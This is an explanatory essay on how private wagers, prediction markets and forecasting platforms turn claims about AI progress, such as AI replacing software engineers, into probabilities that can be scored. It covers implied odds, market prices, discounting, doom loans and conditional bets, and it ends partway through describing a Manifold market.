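# Wagers and prediction markets as tools for forecasting AI progress

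## How a bet turns a claim about AI into a probability

People who disagree about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes bet on it. The bet may be a private wager between two researchers or a trade on a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. The bettors have to agree in advance on what would prove one of them wrong. The terms they accept imply a probability at which the bet would be fair, and anyone can later check that probability against the outcome. People have bet this way on the Turing test, economic growth and jobs, and forecasters use much the same arithmetic when no money is at stake.

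### A claim that nobody can score

"AI will replace software engineers" is a natural subject for such a bet, but bettors can't use the claim as worded because it doesn't give a date, a probability or a way to measure replacement.

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at Davos that a model might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all of what software engineers do end-to-end" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Reports of the claim differed. *We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do* (Rahul M, 2026) included the hesitations that came before it ("I think… I don't know…"). *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* (Small, 2026) opened by describing engineers as a species close to extinction. Its headline turned Amodei's claim about what a model can do into one about what happens to people.

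In January 2027, the two sides would have no clear way to decide who was right. Amodei's "might" fits a 5% chance as well as a 60% one, so neither outcome would prove him wrong, and nobody has defined "most" of the job. A prediction by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, is just as hard to test. According to Infobae's *El creador de Claude Code prevé que los empleos de ingeniero* (2026), he told CNN that software engineering jobs will start to disappear before the end of 2026, and that he cannot foresee how long the change will take. iDNES.cz's *Muž, který naučil AI programovat. Boris Cherny z Anthropicu mění práci lidí*, which also draws on CNN, reports only that he expects the profession to begin to change markedly by the end of the year. A handful of lost jobs would be enough to make the Infobae version true, and a new job description might be enough for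 the Czech one.

Sceptics also make claims that are hard to bet on. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that AI shortens the time spent writing code, but that better models alone will not automate deciding what to build and delivering it. "Won't" has no deadline, so a bet on it could never pay out in their favour. They also reject layoffs as a signal, because the research they cite finds that AI acts through slower hiring. Someone counting layoffs and someone counting vacancies could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same year.

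Wording can shift a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, cites a survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement over dates to definitions, but add that people with similar training who look at the same data still differ widely. A wager at least makes people state their definitions, since few will put up money before they know what they are betting on.

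### The parts of a wager

A bet that somebody can settle needs an event, a deadline and stakes (what each bettor loses if wrong). It also needs resolution criteria (the written rules for deciding who wins) and a resolver, which is the person, company or voting system that applies them.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out all of these for a wager that five people made on the social network X in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak. The criteria specify which government series to use. They define the peak as the highest quarter up to one year earlier, so that a rebound from a deep recession does not count, and they divide GDP by the human population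 even if statisticians later include AI systems in the population. If the figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the government's third estimate. Disputes go to a neutral arbiter whom the parties have yet to choose. Nobody holds the money in escrow, so the bettors' reputations are the only security.

Most of these clauses prevent a win on a technicality, and none concerns the cause of the growth. Although the title includes "AI-driven", MacAskill's side would win even if the boom had nothing to do with AI. GDP per person is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the bettors disagree about.

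The claim about engineers needs a proxy too. For example, Ana could bet Ben that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate of employed software developers for 2028 will be at least 20% below its estimate for 2025. This bet has a date, a measure and a source that neither of them controls, but it still differs from the original claim. AI replaces engineers when it does work that a firm would otherwise employ an engineer to do, and this can happen while the number employed holds steady, if firms respond by ordering more software. The number can also fall in a recession unrelated to AI.

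### From odds to a probability

Say that Ana stakes $30 against Ben's $70. If the event has probability p, she gains $70 with probability p and loses $30 with probability 1 − p, so on average she makes 70p − 30(1 − p) dollars. That comes to zero when p is 0.30. In general, someone who stakes a to win b breaks even when

pb − (1 − p)a = 0, that is, when p = a/(a + b).

A bet's implied probability is the stake divided by the sum of the stake and the possible gain. For the growth wager, this is 60,000/(60,000 + 240,000), or 20%, the figure the parties give.

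The probability implied by a bet sets a limit on each side's estimate, but it may not be what either side believes. If Ana risks $30 to win $70 and thinks the chance is 40%, she expects to make 0.4 × 70 − 0.6 × 30 = $10, but she would also accept these terms if she thought it was 90%. Her acceptance shows only that she puts the chance at 30% or more, and Ben's shows only that he puts it at 30% or less. Even this assumes that both are betting to make money, and some people bet for publicity or as insurance.

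The formula also leaves out time, which matters for bets that run for a decade. Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's public registry, accepts only even odds, so the formula gives 50%. The winner's charity receives both stakes plus half the investment income. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* works through a $1,000 bet over ten years at a 7% return, in which the winning charity receives about $2,967. If the bettor had instead invested the $1,000 for charity at the same rate, the charity would have received about $1,967 regardless of who was right. The true break-even chance is therefore 1,967/2,967, or roughly 66%. The opponent needs the same chance of winning to break even, so if both care only about what their charities receive, their probabilities must differ by more than 30 percentage points for both to want the bet. The growth wager avoids most of this cost because everyone keeps their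 money until settlement and the sums rise with consumer prices.

### How a market sets a price

A wager requires two people to find each other and agree on odds, but a market removes that need. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990), an early account of how this works, begins with John and Mary, who each hand $5 to a friend and bet on whether it will rain on Monday. Hanson then replaces the friend with a bank that sells anyone a pair of coupons for $10. One coupon is worth $10 if it rains, and the other is worth $10 if it does not. Exactly one coupon will pay, so the bank runs no risk. Mary buys a pair, keeps the coupon she believes in and sells the other to anyone who wants it. If the "$10 if rain" coupon trades at $3.20, the traders currently put the chance of rain at 32%.

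Markets today mostly use contracts that pay $1, so the price can be read directly as a probability. A buyer at price q stakes q to gain 1 − q, and the formula above gives q/(q + 1 − q), which is q. A price of 32 cents therefore implies a probability of 32%. A trader who believes the probability is 40% expects to make 8 cents on each contract at that price and has a reason to keep buying until the price reaches 40 cents.

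On many exchanges, traders bet against each other through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell. If the best offer to buy "Yes" is 31 cents and the best offer to sell is 33, anyone who wants to trade immediately pays 33 or accepts 31, and the true consensus lies somewhere in between. The seller doesn't need to own a contract beforehand. If one person will pay 33 cents for Yes and another will pay 67 cents for No, the exchange takes the dollar and issues the pair of contracts, as Hanson's bank does.

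Where traders are few, an automated market maker can take the other side of trades. This program always offers to buy and sell, at prices that depend only on the contracts it holds. One simple version keeps the product of its Yes and No holdings constant and sets the price of Yes at the No holding divided by the total. Suppose it holds 100 of each, so that Yes costs 50 cents, and a trader pays $25. The program turns the money into 25 new pairs of Yes and No contracts, which brings it to 125 of each, then hands over Yes contracts until the product is back at 10,000. It keeps 80 Yes and gives the trader 45, at an average of about 56 cents. The new price is 125/205, or 61 cents. Because $25 was enough to move the published probability by eleven points, readers should know how little money is behind such a price. Hanson wanted sponsors to fund these programs, since the sponsor's losses go to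 traders who move the price toward the eventual answer.

### Where the practice came from

Hanson intended his paper to reform science. He complained that academics are rewarded for being popular rather than right, and he wanted open markets on disputed questions, with independent judges to settle them. In his example, Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift geologists dismissed, could have offered a token bet at 1-to-4 odds. His opponents would then have had to bet against him or leave unchallenged a 20% chance that he was right. Hanson found a precedent from around 1651, when chemical physicians challenged the medical schools to bet 300 florins on whose patients would have fewer funerals. *Social Epistemology* published a journal version of the paper, *Could gambling save science?*, in 1995. Academics at the University of Iowa had been running small real-money markets on elections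 since 1988. Long Bets, founded by Kevin Kelly and Stewart Brand, opened in 2002. Kelly explains in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* that they wanted to encourage people who make predictions to be responsible for them. Long Bets is still resolving bets, though according to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* it never really caught on.

### Four kinds of venue

What a bettor can lose, and who decides the outcome, differ a good deal from one venue to another.

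In a private wager with public terms, the bettors risk their own money and reputations, and they usually settle the bet between themselves. *Long Term Bets* describes an agreement confirmed by email as the easiest arrangement. It suggests a joint investment account for larger sums or bettors who trust each other less, and Long Bets for those who hardly trust each other. Under the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, each side pays at least $200 upfront and publishes an argument for its view, and the bet must run for at least two years. If the bettors cannot agree on who won, the foundation decides.

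Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money exchanges where strangers trade against each other and prices change throughout the day. Kalshi, which operates under US federal regulation, settles contracts itself by rules it publishes in advance. Polymarket runs on a blockchain, and holders of a crypto token vote on disputed outcomes. Traders on Manifold also buy and sell at market prices, but they use play money, so a careless trader loses little besides standing. The user who wrote a question on Manifold normally resolves it.

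Metaculus is a forecasting platform, a site where people enter probabilities and later receive a score. They don't trade, so there is no counterparty or market price. The site's staff resolve the questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead lists Metaculus among the prediction markets and describes it as using virtual currency.

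One dispute has appeared in three of these forms. In the Long Now Foundation's *Bet 1*, with stakes of $20,000, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicts that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bets that one will. *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) leaves the detailed procedure to a committee. Because the bet is at even odds, we can infer only which outcome each man thinks more likely. On Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), 524 forecasters together gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance in 2025. That year, the price on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* was 60%. The two figures may come from different months, which could explain some of the gap. It may also be that a Manifold trader who thought 60% too low would have had to tie up play money until 2029 to profit.

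### Scoring the number afterwards

The Brier score is the usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy once questions have resolved. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it pass a given coding test by June? | 0.90 | 1 | 0.01 |
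| Will its maker release it by September? | 0.70 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Will a rival beat its score by December? | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared errors sum to 0.54, which gives a Brier score of 0.18. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so this forecaster did somewhat better than that, and one confident but wrong forecast accounts for nearly all of the error. Lee and colleagues report a score of 0.096 for a group of top human forecasters on one benchmark and 0.121 for the median forecast of the general public.

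Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. A person who believes p and reports f expects a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p. The logarithmic score, a common alternative, has the same property but penalizes extreme errors more heavily. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.1% gets almost the same Brier penalty as a forecast of 1%, but its logarithmic penalty is 50% larger.

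Calibration is only the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. To test this, an analyst sorts forecasts into bands, perhaps five percentage points wide, and averages the gaps between forecast and frequency. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. If three events out of ten happen, a forecaster who gave all ten a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster who gave the three 90% and the other seven 10% was slightly too cautious in both directions, but has a better score of 0.01.

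A single wager supplies only one question, and even three are far too few to test calibration. A forecast of 20% will score 0.04 if US growth stays below the threshold through 2033 and 0.64 if it doesn't. Neither score could show that 20% was wrong, because an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen but sometimes does. Only a long run of settled questions could show that, and Sarma and colleagues report that forecasting of human-level AI does not yet have one.

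## What a stake reveals about belief, and when it misleads

A pundit who says that AI will soon replace most engineers may believe it or may only want attention, and listeners usually can't tell which. In simple cases a stake solves this problem, as advocates of betting say, because an insincere claim becomes expensive once the speaker has to put money on it. But bets on AI often combine small sums, money locked up for years, and a predicted event that would change what money is worth. All three make a stake weaker evidence of belief, especially the last.

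### The case for betting

In the reformed science that Hanson imagined, colleagues expect anyone who makes a claim to "put up or shut up" with at least a token bet, and somebody keeps statistics on how well each person does. The size of the stakes mattered little to him. He thought that even a very cautious academic could afford to risk $10 a year, which would be enough to build a reputation score.

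The economist Alex Tabarrok argued in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) that a bet costs a bullshitter more than it costs an honest forecaster. He was responding to a dispute over Nate Silver, whose election model then put the odds of Barack Obama's re-election at between 3 and 4 to 1. Silver had offered one of his critics a bet, and the public editor of the *New York Times*, which hosted his blog, objected that this was inappropriate for a Times journalist. Suppose a forecaster announces 80% but privately believes 50%, and agrees to buy or sell $1 contracts at 80 cents. An opponent who also believes 50% will sell him contracts, and he will expect to lose 30 cents on each. That loss is the tax, and it equals the gap between what he says and what he believes. A forecaster who really believes 80% expects to lose nothing at that price.

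Tabarrok also proposed that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary at his model's odds and pick the side at random, so that Silver would have no interest in who won the election. But a random draw also removes the tax on exaggeration, which applies only when an opponent can choose the side. The exaggerating forecaster expects to lose 30 cents a contract on one side and gain 30 cents on the other, so he breaks even on average whatever number he announces.

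Bryan Caplan, another economist, turned the idea into a personal code in Econlib's *The Bettor's Oath* (2012): "When challenged, I will bet on my words, refine them, or recant." Anyone who takes the oath also promises to state reservations before the bet rather than after losing it, to pay promptly and not to shame losers. Because the oath allows people to refine or recant, a challenge can succeed without a bet. Caplan also defended bets on Econlib (2013) as a very good way to find out what people really think and who is right. A bet may do only one of these, since a sincere person can still be wrong.

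### Why an honest person might refuse

Caplan goes further in Econlib's *What a Bet Shows* and advises readers to stop following pundits who won't bet. That makes sense only if refusal is a sign of doubt. Scott Sumner, an economist who does not take bets on his writing, gave other reasons on Econlib in December 2024. Before that year's US presidential election, he had put Donald Trump's chance of winning at 75%, and he recalled the betting markets putting it at 60% to 65%. He estimated that a $100 stake would have earned him about $20 on average, which he decided wasn't worth the trouble of opening an account. He would have had to consult his wife about a large bet, and he is more averse to risk than he was when young. He also knew that he would pay a stranger if he lost but not that a stranger would pay him, so any such bet would favor the stranger.

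A reader of Econlib pointed out that someone who offers to bet on all his opinions will mostly hear from people who know he is wrong. Hanson similarly advised declining odd bets from strangers, even if you can't see how you could lose, because the offer is itself information. Another reader of Caplan's oath worried that if everyone had to bet on their words, an expert could profit by making deliberately bad arguments until somebody bet against him.

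Small bets have the opposite problem, because people may accept them without meaning much by it. A commenter on Econlib (2016) doubted that Caplan's outstanding bets added up to even $1,000 and called them a pittance compared with his salary. The economist Tyler Cowen, who has often argued with Caplan about betting, compared small personal bets to loyalty to a sports team, where the reward is pride. In the same 2013 post, which prompted Tabarrok's *Bets and Beliefs* on Marginal Revolution, he wrote that to learn what a person really thinks, one should look at whom they married and how they spend their money and time. Tabarrok answered that even small bets cause people to change what they say, a claim that experiments can test.

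It is hard to choose a stake that tests belief, because a sum that most people would risk is too small to outweigh their other motives, and a sum large enough to do so gives honest people a reason to decline. In a common model of risk aversion, satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. Under this model, someone with $100,000 should accept an even-odds bet of $100 if she thinks her chance of winning is barely above 50%, but she should want a chance of at least 63% before staking $50,000, half her wealth. Risk aversion is therefore a good reason to turn down the larger bet and a poor excuse for turning down the smaller one, but hassle or pride can easily outweigh $100.

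Even a serious stake may reflect something other than belief. The economics blogger Noah Smith, quoted in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, argued that the risk of a bet depends on what else the bettor owns. The physicist Stephen Hawking, who had devoted much of his work to black holes, bet that they didn't exist, so winning would have been some consolation if he had turned out to be studying nothing real. A software engineer could likewise bet that AI will cut employment in her field because that is when she would most need the money. Marginal Revolution concedes the point in principle and adds that Smith himself once made a pair of bets arranged so that he couldn't lose. Tabarrok thinks such cases are unusual, since most personal bets concern events that aren't tied to the value of any other asset. Bets on AI and jobs may be an exception, because many of the people who care enough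 to bet also work in the industry or own shares in it.

Cowen had earlier suggested that scholars publish their investment portfolios instead, as their "real bets". Caplan replied on Econlib that a portfolio shows its owner's views on only a narrow range of tightly bundled questions. His later Econlib post *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* gives an example. Suppose he predicts that unemployment will fall to 4%, and a critic tells him to borrow as much as he can and buy shares. If investors already expect 4%, share prices already reflect it, so he can believe his forecast without wanting to buy shares. By the same reasoning, someone who expects rapid progress in AI need not own stock in a chip maker. A bet with a named opponent avoids this problem because the opponent disagrees by definition.

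Cowen also worried that a duty to bet would become "a tax upon ideas". Caplan replied that it taxes only people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. Hanson draws nearly the same line and would excuse anyone merely offering an interesting idea to think about. The distinction is sensible, though an audience may not always notice whether a speaker is offering an idea or standing by a claim.

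Some people reject the norm altogether. When the essayist Freddie deBoer proposed a bet on AI's economic effects to the blogger Scott Alexander, one of his readers called betting on one's opinions "a social norm imported from the culture of traders". The reader argued that traders bet all day, so one who is suddenly too scared to bet looks suspicious, but an ordinary person who declines does not. Another reader defended the bet because it would make both men write down specific conditions, and he didn't care how much money they put up, if any. This defense seems stronger to me than one based on stakes, but it supports precise written forecasts, which people can also make without betting.

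### From a market price to its traders' beliefs

*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) shows that a market price can differ widely from traders' average belief, though people often treat the two as the same. In the paper's model, traders care only about expected profit, and each has a fixed budget unrelated to their beliefs. Traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies therefore spend their whole budgets on Yes, and everyone else spends theirs on No.

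Suppose traders with 30% of the money think an event has a 95% chance of happening, and the rest think it has a 25% chance. Their average belief, weighted by money, is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 25, or 46%. If they have $100 in total, the optimists spend $30 on Yes contracts and the pessimists spend $70 on No contracts. Each Yes contract is paired with a No contract, so the two groups must buy equal numbers. They each get 100 contracts when Yes costs 30 cents and No costs 70 cents. The Yes price is 16 points below the average belief, and it would stay at 30 cents if the optimists became 99% sure.

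The price in this model equals the share of money held by people who put the event's probability above the price. If the price is π, the average belief can lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π². A price of 50 cents allows any average from 25% to 75%, while a price of 90 cents narrows the range to 81–99%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that traders stake everything they have on the slightest edge. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, instead assumed that traders have the logarithmic attitude to risk described above, so they bet more as the gap between belief and price grows. If wealth is also unrelated to belief, and nobody is using the market as insurance, the price equals the average belief. The price in the example would then be 46 cents. If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the price is the average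 belief weighted by wealth.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz then tried other attitudes to risk. When beliefs were spread evenly over a range of ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average belief. The gap grew as they widened the range, but it generally stayed very small for prices between 20 and 80 cents. They also looked at the 2004 US presidential election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win. For every combination of risk attitude and spread of beliefs they tried, the average belief that fitted both figures was close to 55%. This was an easy test, however, because the model's errors are smallest when the price is near 50 cents.

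They warn that the approximation may fail when beliefs are very dispersed, especially when traders fall into two camps. Opinion on advanced AI may well be this divided, since experts with the same data disagree by decades about when it will arrive. A price of 30 cents could come from traders who mostly believe the probability is about 30%, or from a confident minority betting against a doubtful majority.

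For someone who only wants a forecast, this may not matter. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a reply to an early draft of Manski's paper, called the paper something of a red herring. Supporters of markets claim that the price predicts events well, and Manski neither disputed that nor offered a better way to combine traders' information. The reply is fair, but it makes the case for markets depend on how well prices have predicted questions that are now settled, rather than on theory.

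### Money locked up for ten years

The cost of waiting, which raises the break-even chance on Long Bets, also distorts market prices. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if an event happens, and a trader thinks the chance is 50%. At 5% annual interest, 61 cents in the bank would grow to about $1 in that time (1/1.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.61), so the contract is worth only about 31 cents to her (0.50 × 0.61). Reading her highest offer as a probability would understate her estimate by 19 percentage points.

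She would also pay no more than 31 cents for the No contract, although a new pair of Yes and No contracts costs a dollar. So she would buy Yes at 31 cents or less and sell it only at 69 cents or more. If everyone agrees with her, nobody trades, and the last recorded price could be anywhere in between. Two people will trade and hold their contracts to the end only if the probabilities they give to their own sides winning add up to at least 1.63, which is what $1 grows to in ten years. Those probabilities would add up to 1 if they agreed, so they must disagree by at least 63 percentage points.

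Prices for unlikely events are distorted most. Even a trader who is certain that something won't happen should pay at most 61 cents for a No contract that matures in ten years, so she would have no reason to correct a Yes price of 39 cents. With one year left, Yes could still trade at almost 5 cents for the same reason.

Hanson foresaw the problem and suggested remedies. The bank that holds the stakes can pay interest on them, or the bettors can stake shares instead of cash, so that the winner also collects the dividends and growth. A trader can also sell early, and Hanson noted that fifty-year-olds buy forty-year bonds without expecting to live to ninety. But the resale price depends on what other traders think at the time, and a wealthy trader could keep a price wrong until the others give up.

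### When winning changes what money is worth

Interest affects every long bet. With bets on transformative AI, a dollar may also be worth much more or less to the winner than it was when the bet began. Hanson gave two examples in 1990. Few people would bet that nuclear war will destroy most of civilization, even if they wanted the insurance, because they couldn't count on the banks surviving to pay them. Few would bet that technology will soon make everyone too rich to care about money, even if they believed it.

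To see the size of the effect, let v be the value of a dollar to the trader if the event happens, compared with its value if it doesn't. A trader who gives the event probability p and buys at price q breaks even when

pv(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, that is, when q = pv/(pv + 1 − p).

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens. If a dollar would be worth the same to the buyer whether or not it happens, the most she should pay equals her probability of the event. A buyer who sees a 50% chance of extreme abundance, in which an extra dollar would be worth a tenth as much to her, should pay no more than 0.05/0.55, or about 9 cents. An engineer who buys the contract as insurance against AI has the opposite bias. If she gives the event a 20% chance but would value money twice as much if it happened, she should be willing to pay up to 0.4/1.2, or about 33 cents.

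The 2026 growth wager shows how agreed odds can change in meaning when money is worth more in one outcome than the other. Its terms imply a 20% chance of explosive growth if money is worth the same either way. But if MacAskill and his partners expected a dollar to be worth half as much to them after such a boom, they would need to put its chance at 33% or more for the bet to be worth taking. Their acceptance still implies a minimum probability, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how they would value the winnings.

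A payout would be worthless to a trader after human extinction, so a self-interested trader would pay nothing for a contract that pays out if it happens. Even someone who is 90% sure that AI will kill everyone can only lose an ordinary bet on it, because they wouldn't be alive to collect their winnings. Readers could therefore learn almost nothing about the risk from a market price near zero.

### Bets in which the pessimist is paid first

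The obvious fix is to pay the pessimist in advance. In 2017, Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. In 2024, Vasco Grilo made a similar bet with Greg Colbourn. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. Colbourn will owe him €20,000, also adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027.

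A bet on doom can be made as a loan that the borrower repays only if the world survives. Suppose someone receives $1 now and repays $2 in ten years unless doom comes first, which he gives probability d. At 5% interest after inflation, the expected repayment is worth 2(1 − d)/1.63 today, so he expects to gain only if d is above about 19%. The lender expects to gain only if she puts doom below about 19%, assuming the borrower is sure to pay if the world survives.

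The table shows how high the borrower's estimated probability of doom must be for him to gain from the loan. This threshold depends strongly on the interest rate and the length of the loan.

| Terms: repay double after | 2% interest | 5% interest | 10% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years and 8 months (Grilo–Colbourn) | 46% | 40% | 29% |
| 10 years | 39% | 19% | Gains at any estimate |
| 13 years (Caplan–Yudkowsky) | 35% | 6% | Gains at any estimate |

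Repaying double after 13 years is equivalent to paying only about 5.5% interest a year. Someone whose money would otherwise earn more than that could accept Caplan's terms even if they thought AI was harmless. If Yudkowsky's money would otherwise earn 5%, his acceptance implies only that he put the chance of doom by 2030 above 6%, which is a very mild version of his views.

Colbourn's terms are much harsher, at about 21% a year on top of inflation, but they reveal less about his belief in doom than they seem to, because he gave other reasons for accepting them. By Grilo's account, he thought extinction was as likely as not by a little after January 2028, which puts his estimate for the end of 2027 just under 50%, above the 40% threshold. But he also thought €10,000 would do more good at PauseAI in 2024 than nearly twice as much would at the end of 2027, and he wanted to show publicly how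 seriously he took the danger. He also expected his own investments to more than double over the same period if the world survived. Someone who expects that can profit from borrowing on these terms even if the risk of doom is zero.

Critics told Colbourn that an ordinary loan would be cheaper. He replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular, and that he was paying about 10% on a loan backed by cryptocurrency. The bet was also hard to secure, because its whole advantage to the borrower was having money to use before the predicted doom, and locking up enough to guarantee repayment would remove that advantage. Grilo therefore had to rely mainly on Colbourn's word, and he expected to receive 90% of the possible benefit. His side of the bet shows his beliefs no more precisely than Colbourn's does. Grilo put the yearly risk of extinction at about one in ten million,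 but someone who put the total risk at 20% could have accepted the same terms.

### What one outcome proves

Winning a single bet can be weak evidence of being the better forecaster, though people tend to treat the winner as the better one. Suppose A gave an event a 70% chance, B gave it 30%, and it happened. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the odds that A was the better forecaster rise by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. Someone who started at even odds should now give A a 70% chance of being the better forecaster. Someone who started at nine to one in favor of B should still favor B by almost four to one.

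If Colbourn and his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, the odds favoring Grilo's view over Colbourn's will only about double, because Colbourn himself gave survival roughly a 50% chance, and the other outcome may leave nobody to update the odds.

The odds of a bet matter too. After Cowen lost a bet with Caplan on US unemployment, a reader of Econlib (2016) pointed out that Cowen had needed only a 9% chance of winning to accept the terms. If someone takes a bet expecting to lose nine times out of ten, losing it is little evidence that he was wrong.

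Caplan agrees that a single bet is only marginally informative. On Econlib, he compares a bet to one tennis match and a betting record to a player's ranking. By 2017 he had won all 14 of his bets, which he took as near-certain proof of superior knowledge and judgment. The chance of such a run would have been one in 16,384 if each bet had been a coin toss, but 23% if he had been a 90% favorite each time. Sumner wrote on Econlib that many of Caplan's bets were pretty lopsided, with opponents who frequently took foolish positions. Choosing such bets takes judgment, but it may not take deep knowledge of their subjects. When the record appeared on Econlib in 2017, a reader objected that 14 wins on one subject would be far more impressive than one win on each of 14 subjects.

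Wins on a single subject may share a cause, which makes them weaker evidence of skill than independent wins. Hanson described Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist who bet on the weather against the bookmaker William Hill and won 80% of about 25 bets a month for half a year. Hanson put the chance of doing this by luck at between one in 200 and one in 10²⁰, depending on how independent the bets were. Similarly, if someone wins five bets on different AI tests because one new training method worked unexpectedly well, those wins are evidence of one correct prediction rather than five.

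A famous wager between scholars shows how much a bet's outcome can depend on its dates. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected a growing population to run short of resources, to name any raw materials he thought would become more expensive. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would. All five metals became cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07.

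Simon's win didn't prove him right about scarcity, though many people took the check as proof. The bet happened to start just after the commodity boom of the 1970s, when metals were expensive and had a long way to fall. In 2010, the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski tested how the bet would have ended in other ten-year windows since 1900, and found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. That doesn't prove Ehrlich right either, because the windows overlap, leaving only about ten separate trials in a century, and because prices can rise in most decades yet still fall over the century if the declines are steep enough.

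## Conditional bets: if a model reaches a given score, will it replace an engineer?

Many bets on AI depend as heavily on their dates as Simon's bet with Ehrlich did. Timing matters much less in a conditional bet. The parties bet on one event, but they cancel the bet and return the stakes unless another event happens first. Since early 2025, Manifold users have been trading in a market of roughly this kind, on whether the first model to score 75% on a very hard exam will be able to replace a software engineer.

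### The price of a bet with a refund

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who treated probabilities as the prices at which a person would bet, used bets of this kind to define conditional probability. Call the condition A and the predicted event B. A buyer pays q for a contract that returns $1 if A and B both happen and nothing if A happens without B. If A doesn't happen, she gets her q back. She breaks even when

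P(A and B)(1 − q) = [P(A) − P(A and B)]q, that is, when q = P(A and B)/P(A).

Say there is a 50% chance that a model passes some test by 2028, and a 10% chance that a model passes it and can also replace an engineer. The fair price of a conditional bet that pays $1 is then 0.1/0.5, or 20 cents.

"If A, then B" can also mean that either A fails or B holds. A bet that pays $1 if this is true would be worth 60 cents, because it would pay in the half of cases where no model passes and in the tenth where a model passes and can replace an engineer. Someone who thought the test impossible would value this bet at nearly a dollar without having any view about engineers, so it's a poor way to settle the argument.

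Traders can also build the refund out of ordinary contracts. In the example, a contract that pays $1 if A and B both happen should cost 10 cents, and one that pays $1 if A doesn't happen should cost 50 cents. Someone who buys one of the first and a fifth of the second spends 20 cents. She receives $1 if both events happen, 20 cents if A doesn't happen and nothing otherwise, as in the conditional bet. The exchange in Hanson's *Conditional Markets* uses similar contracts. It splits a dollar into four contracts, one for each combination of war or no war and troop movement or no troop movement. Traders swap these to set the estimated chance of war with and without the movement.

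Conditional bets suit arguments about AI because they separate disagreement about when a model will pass a test from disagreement about what passing would mean. Suppose Ana gives a model a 90% chance of passing by 2028 and Ben gives it 20%, but both think a model that passed would have a 30% chance of being able to replace an engineer. Ana then puts the chance of both events at 27%, and Ben at 6%. They could bet on the combination at 15%, and onlookers would assume that they disagreed about engineers. A conditional bet would show that they don't, because neither would expect to profit from betting against the other. If Ana instead thought that passing meant a 70% chance of replacement and Ben thought 10%, they could make a conditional bet at 40% without settling their argument about the date.

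A conditional bet still depends partly on timing. If it has no deadline, Ana may be picturing a model from 2027 and Ben one from 2040, when cheaper computing could make almost any model worth using.

### The ZeroPath question

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, and its makers rejected any question that the AI models they tried could answer. When they launched it in January 2025, the best model they tested scored 8.3%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). By mid-March, someone at the software security company ZeroPath, posting as MilfordHammerschmidt, had opened the Manifold market *Will the first AI model that saturates Humanity's Last Exam be employable*.

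The question concerns the first model to score 75 or higher. It resolves Yes if that model could replace a software engineer when it runs inside software that lets it act as an agent. The question's creator decides this by judging whether it would be "cost- and time-effective" for ZeroPath to use the model in place of one of its engineers, or to get the same amount done with fewer people. The model should be able to handle everyday jobs, such as fixing an error that a monitoring service reports or adding a way to cancel a scan. The creator promised not to bet and admitted to being pessimistic about current tests of AI.

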